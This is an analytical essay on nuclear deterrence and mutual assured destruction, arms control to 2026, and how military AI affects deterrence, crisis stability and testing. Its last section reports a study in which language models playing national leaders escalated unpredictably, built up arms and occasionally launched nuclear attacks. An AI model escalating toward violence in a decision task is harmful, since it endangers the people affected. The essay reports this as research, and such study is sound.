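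So the criterion was largely a judgement about when extra warheads stopped being worth buying, and nobody had shown that a smaller loss would fail to deter Soviet leaders. Mao Zedong's threshold was much lower. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. The criterion also did not determine the size of the American arsenal, whose alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons in 1967. Arms Control Wonk quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as writing that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

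According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a critic of the policy, added "mutual" to "assured destruction", creating the acronym MAD.

### What is left after a first strike

Suppose a state keeps 1,000 missiles in underground silos, with one warhead on each, and its rival fires two warheads at every silo. If each incoming warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, the chance that a silo survives both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 40 missiles are left. If a modest improvement in accuracy raises 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of survival falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, leaving about 10 missiles, three-quarters fewer to retaliate with.

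The attacker could not be sure of either figure, because no government can rehearse such an attack. The calculation assumes that warheads fail independently, but debris from the first explosion might destroy the second warhead on its way in. If that always happened, 200 missiles would survive at a kill probability of 0.8. The defender might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

In the next case, the defender also has submarines. The American fleet in McNamara's speech had 41, carrying 656 missiles, or 16 each. If 24 boats are at sea and the attacker cannot find them, 384 more missiles survive. In the last case, the attacker also has a missile defence that stops 80 per cent of the warheads fired at it. The table shows how many warheads would reach the attacker.

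| Defender's forces | No missile defence, kill probability 0.8 | No missile defence, 0.9 | With missile defence, 0.8 | With missile defence, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos only | 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Silos and 24 submarines | 424 | 394 | 85 | 79 |

With submarines at sea, the better warheads reduce the retaliation by only 7 per cent, while the missile defence cuts it from 424 warheads to 85. If each carried one megaton, 85 warheads would fall short of McNamara's criterion, but by the Pentagon's estimates they would still have killed more than 30 million Soviet citizens. It is hard to imagine a political aim worth so many deaths.

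Survivable forces matter most in a crisis, when a leader suspects that the rival is about to attack. Let F be the leader's loss from striking first and suffering retaliation from the rival's surviving forces, W the loss from waiting and being hit first, and q the chance that the rival will attack if the leader waits. Waiting has an expected loss of q × W, so striking first looks better when q is greater than F/W. If W is 100 and both sides' forces are easy to destroy, F might be 10, and striking first would look better once q exceeded 10 per cent. If most forces would survive, F might be 95, and q would have to exceed 95 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation. When forces are easy to destroy, it knows that even a slight suspicion could lead the other side to attack, which gives it a reason to strike first.

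*The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate limits, calls this pressure the "use them or lose them" dilemma. Strategists who accept this reasoning regard submarines as stabilising and large, accurate land-based missiles as destabilising, because such missiles threaten the rival's land-based missiles and are themselves easy to target. Putting several warheads on each missile adds to the instability, because an attacker then needs fewer missiles. To aim two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, it needs 2,000 missiles with one warhead each, but only 667 with three. A state with 1,000 three-warhead missiles could therefore attack all its rival's silos and keep a third of its force in reserve.

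A limited missile defence is destabilising too, because it is most useful to the side that strikes first. If a country has 100 interceptors that never miss and its rival launches 1,000 missiles, 900 will get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys all but 40 of those missiles, its interceptors could stop the rest.

Researchers disagree about whether more weapons make peace safer. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a formal model in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a reply in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, traced their results to questionable assumptions about when a state would attack. In most of the reply's alternative models, an arms race was unlikely to produce stable peace, and cutting both arsenals to moderate levels did not appear to make war more likely. The case for near-complete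 disarmament was more doubtful, because a few hidden weapons could then be decisive.

### The 1972 agreement to stay vulnerable

By 1966 the Soviet Union had started to deploy interceptors around Moscow. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to the president, listed this among the events forcing a decision on an American system. In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a secret letter that each side would feel compelled to match the other, so that both would incur "colossal costs" without making their peoples much safer (quoted in Perkovich, *No Losers*). Pentagon studies supported him, finding that a nuclear exchange would kill very large numbers of Americans and Soviets whether the United States defended 25 cities, about 52 or none.

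Kosygin was not persuaded at first. When he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, he objected that defensive weapons saved lives and that the offensive ones were the problem. This common-sense objection would be right if the number of attacking missiles stayed the same. But a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate will add missiles, usually at less cost than the interceptors needed to stop them.

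The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, together with an interim agreement on missile numbers. They promised not to build nationwide missile defences. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to a single site. They also agreed not to develop interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each government was in effect leaving its own population exposed so that the other would not feel driven to build more missiles or to strike early.

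In the arming game, having the only shield (T) might have been attractive, but the rival would soon have offset it, leaving both sides with the cost of mutual racing (R). Cheating was also slow and visible, because a nationwide defence needs huge radars that take years to build. The Soviet Union did break the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the rules did not allow one, but it later corrected the violation.

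The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is weaker evidence that both governments had embraced MAD than it may seem. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the Nixon administration used it to serve several purposes. Some supporters valued stability, some saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament, and some hoped for an advantage over the Soviet Union. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against states such as Iran and North Korea. Perkovich points out that Russia was complying at the time.

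### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

Even if a state could retaliate, it might not. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, deterrence has failed, and destroying the enemy's cities will not bring back the dead. Retaliation may also provoke another attack. An enemy who expects the victim to reason this way might conclude that the threat is a bluff. The problem is worse when a state threatens nuclear war to protect an ally, because it would be risking its own cities to avenge another country's.

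The threat can deter even when retaliation is unlikely, partly because the damage would be enormous. An enemy would have to be almost certain that the threat was a bluff before attacking, and few leaders would stake their country on the belief that a government would not retaliate after they had destroyed its cities.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered a different answer, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can threaten to take a step, such as a blockade or a troop movement, that might lead to nuclear war through a mistake or a loss of control, without threatening to start one deliberately. The threat is believable because the state would probably survive carrying it out.

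Suppose two states dispute something worth 5 to one of them and 20 to the other, and both value war at −100 and backing down at 0. A state will accept a confrontation with a chance p of war if (1 − p) times the stake is greater than 100p. The first state's limit is 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent, and the second's is 20/120, or about 16.7 per cent. In a confrontation with a 10 per cent risk of war, the first state should give way. Schelling's idea explains how nuclear threats can matter in disputes that nobody would deliberately start a nuclear war over. But neither state knows the other's limit, and the risk has to be real. Ten such confrontations would have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one war.

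Philosophers took up the harder case, in which deterrence needs a firm intention to retaliate. Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), considered someone who can probably prevent a terrible wrong only by intending to respond in a way that would kill many innocent people and do no good. He drew three paradoxes from it:

- It can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do.
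- A rational and good person may be unable to form that intention, knowing that when the time came there would be no good reason to act on it.
- It may therefore be right for such a person to become worse on purpose, for example by cultivating a desire for revenge.

Kavka later made the second point with an example that doesn't involve weapons. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would get the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you then drank the toxin. You know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to, however much you want the money.

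David Gauthier replied in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that the second paradox rests on a mistake about what to evaluate. Suppose the value of no attack is 0, of an attack without retaliation −100, and of an attack with retaliation −120. Without an intention to retaliate, the chance of attack is 20 per cent and the expected value is −20. With the intention, the chance is 1 per cent and the expected value is −1.2, so the intention is clearly the better policy. Gauthier held that if a policy is rational to adopt, it is rational to carry out, even in the 1 per cent of cases where retaliating makes the outcome worse by 20. The attack gives the agent no new reason to reconsider, because the original calculation already included that possibility.

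David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), thought that Kavka and Gauthier had confused two questions: whether it is rational to make yourself into someone who would retaliate, and whether retaliating would itself be rational. The first might be rational even if the second is not, just as you can have a good reason to take a drug that makes you reckless without having a good reason for each reckless act that follows. Lewis also doubted that real deterrence required anyone to become committed to retaliating. An enemy facing thousands of surviving warheads cannot know what the people in charge of them will do, and this uncertainty deters even if those people have no settled intention to retaliate.

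Lewis has the stronger argument. Holding fire still saves the victim 20, and the benefits of having made the threat are in the past whichever choice the victim makes. By 1994, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier no longer held that it is rational to carry out a deterrent threat that has failed. A government can therefore maintain a nuclear deterrent rationally even if using it in retaliation would be irrational. Deterrence then depends on the enemy being unsure whether the government would hold fire. Governments can increase that uncertainty by letting commanders fire without new orders or by automating part of the decision, but both measures also make an accidental launch more likely.

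### Near-misses

Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. Real incidents soon provided examples. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. By some crew members' accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. In November 1979, the computers of the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five.

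More than 60 years without nuclear war between the superpowers is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of such a war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 60 years would be 55 per cent; at 2 per cent a year, it would be 30 per cent. The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, which would give only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

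A defender of MAD can point out that people caught the errors in 1979 and 1983, and that they had time to do so partly because their side could still have retaliated after waiting. This reply is fair but weaker where governments keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert at the start of 2026, according to Beijing Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

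Near-misses are the strongest evidence against the claim that MAD is good for everyone. If MAD reduced the yearly chance of a great-power war from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent but made such a war 100 times as destructive, the expected harm per year would be 25 times as high. But no state could choose by itself between a world with MAD and one without it. A government whose rival keeps its weapons may still do best to keep its own, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

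### Counterforce and the race that did not stop

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors were making such attacks much more feasible. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine-launched missile had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. If two warheads were fired at each of 1,000 silos, 828 missiles would survive at the 1985 rate and 40 at the 2017 rate.

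States usually protect their missiles from a first strike by putting them on submarines or mobile launchers, because an attacker has to find them before it can hit them. Lieber and Press argued that satellites, drones and faster data processing were making these easier to find too, and AI may speed this up. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, writing in 2016 about American policy towards China, doubted that such advances would give the United States much protection. An attacker would still lose a few cities if it missed even a few missiles, and a state that fears a first strike will buy more missiles or put them on higher alert.

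If Lieber and Press are right, relying on MAD is rational only while a state's forces can survive its rival's efforts to find and destroy them. The state would have to keep improving those forces to be sure of a second strike, so some of the arming that MAD was supposed to make pointless would become necessary.

The superpowers behaved as if they believed this. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended putting multiple warheads on missiles in 31 submarines and on 400 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even though the United States could already meet McNamara's criterion. By the mid-1970s, a statement at a U.S. Congress hearing described declared policy as moving from mutual assured destruction to flexible response, or limited nuclear war. At their peaks, the American stockpile held about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet one about 40,000, although by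 McNamara's figures a few hundred delivered warheads would have met his criterion.

Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), argues that this was more than bureaucratic momentum. American leaders doubted that the nuclear stalemate would last, worried about how others saw the balance, and thought that the United States could gain from a contest in accuracy and submarine detection. He says they also used arms control to steer the race towards technologies in which the United States was ahead. Glaser's finding that most of the famous build-ups were suboptimal supports the opposing view, that the leaders were wrong and bought far more than they needed. Whether or not they were right, MAD made a deliberate attack irrational but left T attractive enough to leaders on both sides that they kept arming.

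### Nuclear limits in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but in *The Aftermath* the Federation of American Scientists found no sign of a formal answer before the deadline. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States wanted a new and improved treaty instead.

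The two countries lost information about each other's arsenals as well as limits on them. Each can use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, and both have missiles that could carry more. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, warns that losing data exchanges and a standing channel for talks encourages each side to plan for the worst.

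Nuclear arms control talks have not resumed. Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of a resumed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

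China has never accepted such limits and argues that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. But that arsenal is growing quickly from about 290 warheads in 2019. SIPRI's figure for 2026 is 620 (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600. China has also built some 320 missile silos since 2020, and the US defence department expects it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

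Some American officials think that China wants parity, or the means to coerce its neighbours. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks its leaders mainly fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave them unable to strike back. That fear is reasonable. Attacking 320 silos with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, about two-fifths of what New START let the United States deploy. If each warhead had a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, about 13 missiles would survive. Zhang also points to the 1980s, when China stopped building once it could hit Soviet cities. But a force that can survive an American attack would also let China take greater risks over Taiwan, so we cannot tell from the build-up alone which motive is stronger.

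Thirteen missiles are few enough for a missile shield to matter. In January 2025 Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to stop attacks from peers as well as from weaker states. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with broadly those capabilities would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the office's finding that Russia or China could still overwhelm such a system and get some missiles through. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. He describes a narrower first stage, due by 2028, to defend against surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) adds that flight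 tests for space-based interceptors, which the ABM Treaty would have banned, are to begin in 2027.

Congress may not pay for all this. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a November 2026 draft bill from Senate appropriators cut deeply into a $17 billion request for the project. Chinese planners need years to build missiles and submarines, so they have to decide now how large a shield to prepare for.

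## What states compete over in military AI and what it does to deterrence

Military AI is harder to count than missile silos, radars and interceptors, because much of it is software that armed forces add to equipment they already own. But official budgets and the war in Ukraine show a good deal about what states are buying and how they use it.

### What armed forces do with AI in 2026

Targeting aids search images and signals for possible targets and pass them to a person to check, as the US military's Maven Smart System does. Planning aids help headquarters staff draft and revise operations. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), written on behalf of the software firm Onebrief, reports that the firm's planning software is used by several US combatant commands, each of which runs operations in a region or field. Intelligence agencies use AI to sort and summarise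 reports. Cyber units use it to find and exploit software flaws, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyber operations because they already take place on computers.

Drones are the most visible use of military AI. Many now have terminal autonomy, meaning that a human pilot chooses the target and the drone's software steers the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and that its software identifies targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. The paper's figures for results, such as 180,000 Russian targets hit in May 2026, come from Ukrainian commanders, who have reasons to overstate them. Full autonomy was still rare in October 2025, when Scharre told Rodriguez that people remotely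 controlled most drones at the front and that the drones did not work together. Scharre expects the larger change to come from swarms, in which thousands of drones coordinate an attack from several directions without waiting for orders.

Russia mass-produces drones too. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, but Ferguson thinks Russia lags badly in chips, data centres and AI models. China has made "intelligentised" warfare an official aim since 2019. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to build 8 to 15 million drones this year, and Chinese firms have flown more than 30,000 at once in displays. But China has not fought a war since 1979, so it has little combat data for training military AI.

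Neither China nor the United States publishes a military AI budget. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Chinese procurement records, that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The United States publishes much more about its spending. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War, as the US defence department is now called, requests the following.

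| Item | Request | Share of the $1,450 billion total |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, defences against drones, and their logistics and personnel | $53.6 billion | 3.7% |
| Government-owned AI computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion | 3.2% |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | $2.4 billion | 0.2% |
| Projects to speed up AI use, including in cyber operations and intelligence reporting | $0.5 billion | less than 0.1% |
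| Total | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

All of this money depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The budget of the department's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of that is in the regular budget. By June, Senate appropriators doubted that another reconciliation bill would pass, according to *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026). The appropriators' own bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That is about 12 per cent of the sum in the table's first row.

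*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion. He spoke of hundreds of thousands of attack drones this year and millions later.

### Whether "arms race" fits

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre relied on Wallace's observation that military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, and by more than 10 per cent in an arms race. The best estimate he had of American spending on military AI was $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

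That figure will be out of date if Congress funds the request. Excluding drones, the AI items in the table total $48.9 billion, which is nearly ten times as much and 3.4 per cent of a much larger budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the whole request is 42 per cent larger than this year's budget, far above Wallace's mark. Without the $350 billion that depends on reconciliation, however, the increase is about 9 per cent before inflation. Senate appropriators would restore nearly $69 billion of that $350 billion.

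An arms race also needs a second state, and China's announced defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year since 2022. Many analysts think its actual spending is higher than announced. Multiplying the two states' growth rates, as Wallace did, gives 42 × 7 = 294 for the full American request and 9 × 7 = 63 without the reconciliation money. Two powers each growing by 10 per cent would score 100. The result therefore depends mostly on one vote in Congress, over the reconciliation money. The higher score would also reflect a surge by only one side, and Wallace's critics faulted his index for giving high scores in such cases. Most of that surge would pay for munitions, industry and other things unrelated to AI.

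Wallace's measure could also miss a real race. In *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says the department could give up some of its most expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Total spending would then stay flat while rivals faced many more drones. Measured by drones alone, the American build-up is certainly abnormal. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) puts last year's request for autonomous systems at $13.4 billion, a quarter of the new one. But the officials who presented the budget justified it by what drones had done on the battlefield, citing the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon therefore seems to be copying a weapon that works more than responding to a rival's purchases.

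By 2025 Scharre was describing an "adoption competition". He told Rodriguez that American and Chinese forces would have roughly the same technology available, with a gap of 6 to 12 months between the leading laboratories. If the US military is five or perhaps ten years behind those laboratories, a one-year laboratory lead is worth little to it.

Events in 2026 mostly support Scharre on software. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that officials could use AI as advanced as the public's. Lackey points out that funding did not follow. Commands mostly pay for AI software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Lackey's firm would profit from the funding he asks for, but the shortage he describes fits Scharre's argument. The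 Pentagon has also started to reorganise. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

Adoption describes the contest in drones less well, because factories matter there as much as organisation. Ferguson calculates that the American target of 300,000 drones by 2027 is about a twentieth of what Ukraine makes. The United States is trying to start a build-up in drones and computing that may become one side of an arms race, but nobody can show that it already is without Chinese figures for the same items.

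### The security conditions, one at a time

The offence-defence balance depends on what is under attack. Drones seem to have made it harder to take ground. Scharre says Ukraine's front lines barely move, partly because drones spot any force that gathers for an assault. But targets behind the lines have become easier to hit. Ukraine crippled Russia's Black Sea fleet by attacking warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions.

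American budgets allow a rough comparison between the cost of defending against drones and the cost of buying them. The department wants $14.4 billion to protect some 250 sites from drones, an average of about $58 million a site. The US army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones, or about $2,900 each, so the cost of defending one site would buy nearly 20,000 of them. The comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because small drones cannot reach most of those sites, but it suggests why a state might fear for its airfields and refineries even if it no longer fears invasion.

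Analysts disagree about whether military AI favours smaller or larger forces. Scharre thinks cheap drones help smaller and poorer forces relative to larger ones. Ferguson calls that an illusion, because he expects huge drone forces run by AI models in large data centres to dominate, and only major powers can afford them. The fighting so far fits Scharre's view better, but neither the United States nor China has yet used a force of the kind Ferguson describes.

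Military AI does worst on observability. A government that sees a rival has three times as many aircraft can decide against a war, but it cannot see whose swarming software is better, and Scharre notes that the only sure way to find out is to fight. A drone that needs a pilot today may need none after a software update, and a satellite could not photograph the change. There is not even agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Fearon's result that arms races can stop by themselves assumed that each side sees what the other has built. If the two sides cannot see this, each may keep building to be safe, or they may go to war because both expect to win.

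AI also helps states watch each other's conventional forces. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence saw the preparations and shared its evidence with European governments. Surprise attacks that require massed troops are becoming harder, which should reassure states that are content with the status quo.

Drone technology changes quickly, which limits what a state gains by moving first. Ukrainian producers release new versions within weeks, and American officials now also describe drone development in terms of weeks. Suppose a technical lead is worth 12 a year and costs 5 to win. If a rival copies it after three months, the lead is worth only 3, less than it cost. If copying takes two years, it is worth 24. Rivals can usually copy software and drone designs quickly, but trained units, factories and combat data take longer to match and so give a more lasting advantage.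 A brief lead still matters if a state can use it at once, for example to attack a rival's networks, and some people argue that a lead in superintelligence would never fade.

Response time has shortened much more in battle than in peacetime. A government that discovers a rival's new drone usually has months to react, so T is modest and S is bearable. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles has seconds. Navies have had automatic modes for that situation since the 1980s but rarely use them. On land, automated American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Ferguson argues that only AI could respond to an attack by 10,000 autonomous drones. If he is right, machines will fire without human approval in more situations.

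Scharre compares this with high-speed share trading, where programs reacting to each other have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, because a regulator can force every competitor to stop. States have no regulator, so a "flash war" could escalate before anyone had time to stop it. He reports that senior American officers want people to keep control. If Chinese officers want that too, the choice between human and machine speed is an assurance game. But a side that kept human control while its rival automated would get S, which could mean losing a battle within minutes. If S is that bad, even a small doubt about whether the rival will keep human control would push both sides to automate.

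### Pressure to skip tests and human review

Rushing systems into service creates a separate danger. Suppose A and B each decide whether to test a new system fully. If only one side skips full testing, it gains an advantage worth 5 and the other side loses 5. Its decision also creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident, such as an unintended attack, in which each side would lose 30, so the expected loss from accidents is 3 each.

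| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A skips tests** | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides skip tests and each gets −6. If each side lost 60 in an accident, the expected loss would be 6. A side that skipped tests alone would then get −1, and each would get −12 if both skipped them. A side that tested when its rival did not would get −11, so testing would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Competition therefore leads commanders to field systems carelessly only if they value the edge more than they fear an accident, or underestimate how likely an accident is.

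Armed forces have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but they also tolerate accidents, which caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. Scharre's main example of skipped tests is the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. No rival was racing to build the same aircraft, so such pressure can come entirely from within a government, and an agreement with a rival would not remove it.

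American policy in 2026 promotes military AI but also includes some efforts to control it. The June memorandum orders faster adoption, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift away from putting governance first. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI and for an updated directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. In October Hegseth asked officials "which rules can be signed away", while the acting army secretary promised developers more access to test ranges. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers one Senate committee's attempt to set limits.

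Human review can weaken even where the rules require it. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds approving a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts checked each target independently. If Abraham's sources were right, the haste came from a demand for more targets than people could examine, not from facing an AI-armed rival.

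### Finding and stopping nuclear weapons

AI could do the most damage by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on some weapons surviving a first strike. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn held workshops with nuclear and AI experts for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) and concluded that AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040. They stressed that this might happen even if the AI doesn't work well, since a state may react dangerously if it merely believes that its rival can find its missiles.

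Submarines are the hardest targets. Light and radio waves travel only short distances through seawater, so searchers depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise only if the signal reaches a sensor. If searchers lose contact with a submarine moving at 10 knots, a day later it could be anywhere in an area larger than France. An attacker planning a first strike also has to locate almost all of the submarines at once. If it had a 95 per cent chance of knowing where each of 12 submarines was, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 54 per cent chance of knowing where all 12 were.

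Mobile missile launchers are more exposed, since satellites and drones can photograph them and AI can search the images quickly. But a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can move 30 kilometres before a missile from another continent arrives. The attacker would need to watch the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight, and the defender can use tunnels, decoys and bad weather to make this harder.

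AI might also help missile defences tell warheads from decoys. This is hard in space because there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so both follow the same path. Small differences in temperature or movement may reveal a decoy, but the defender has little data on a rival's latest decoys, and the rival can use AI to design better ones. The defence is also limited by the number of interceptors the state has built, which better software cannot increase.

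Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani concluded in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any state a reliable disarming strike, largely because of obstacles like these. Like Geist and Lohn, they still worry about what governments will do if they fear it will.

Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, are less confident. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planning has relied on science advancing at a predictable pace. They calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. They expect AI to do best on problems where proposed solutions are easy to check, including finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles.

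That example is doubtful. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known structures, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of a rival's quietest submarines. A navy can test a new method on its own boats, but it cannot be sure the method would work on an enemy's. Generous and colleagues also acknowledge that, as far as they know, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

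Their point about time is stronger. The United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish the first in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. If a breakthrough in detection came within two years, the time to respond would run out long before a replacement was ready. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, and accept that this might set off an arms race.

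### Decision time and false alarms

AI could give leaders more time in a crisis by analysing warnings faster, but it could also tempt them to trust an alarm they do not understand. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as blood bank supplies. Scharre recounts that Soviet intelligence officers earned credit for filing reports, so they filled the system with worthless data.

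A modern system would have better data about troops and missiles but still no examples of a nuclear surprise attack to learn from. The rarity of attacks also makes alarms misleading. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. If a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 1 per cent. A leader who knew only that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might launch missiles in response to a false alarm.

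### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The experiment covered five models and three starting scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and the countries they ran tended to build up arms against each other. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mainly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to make it helpful and safe.

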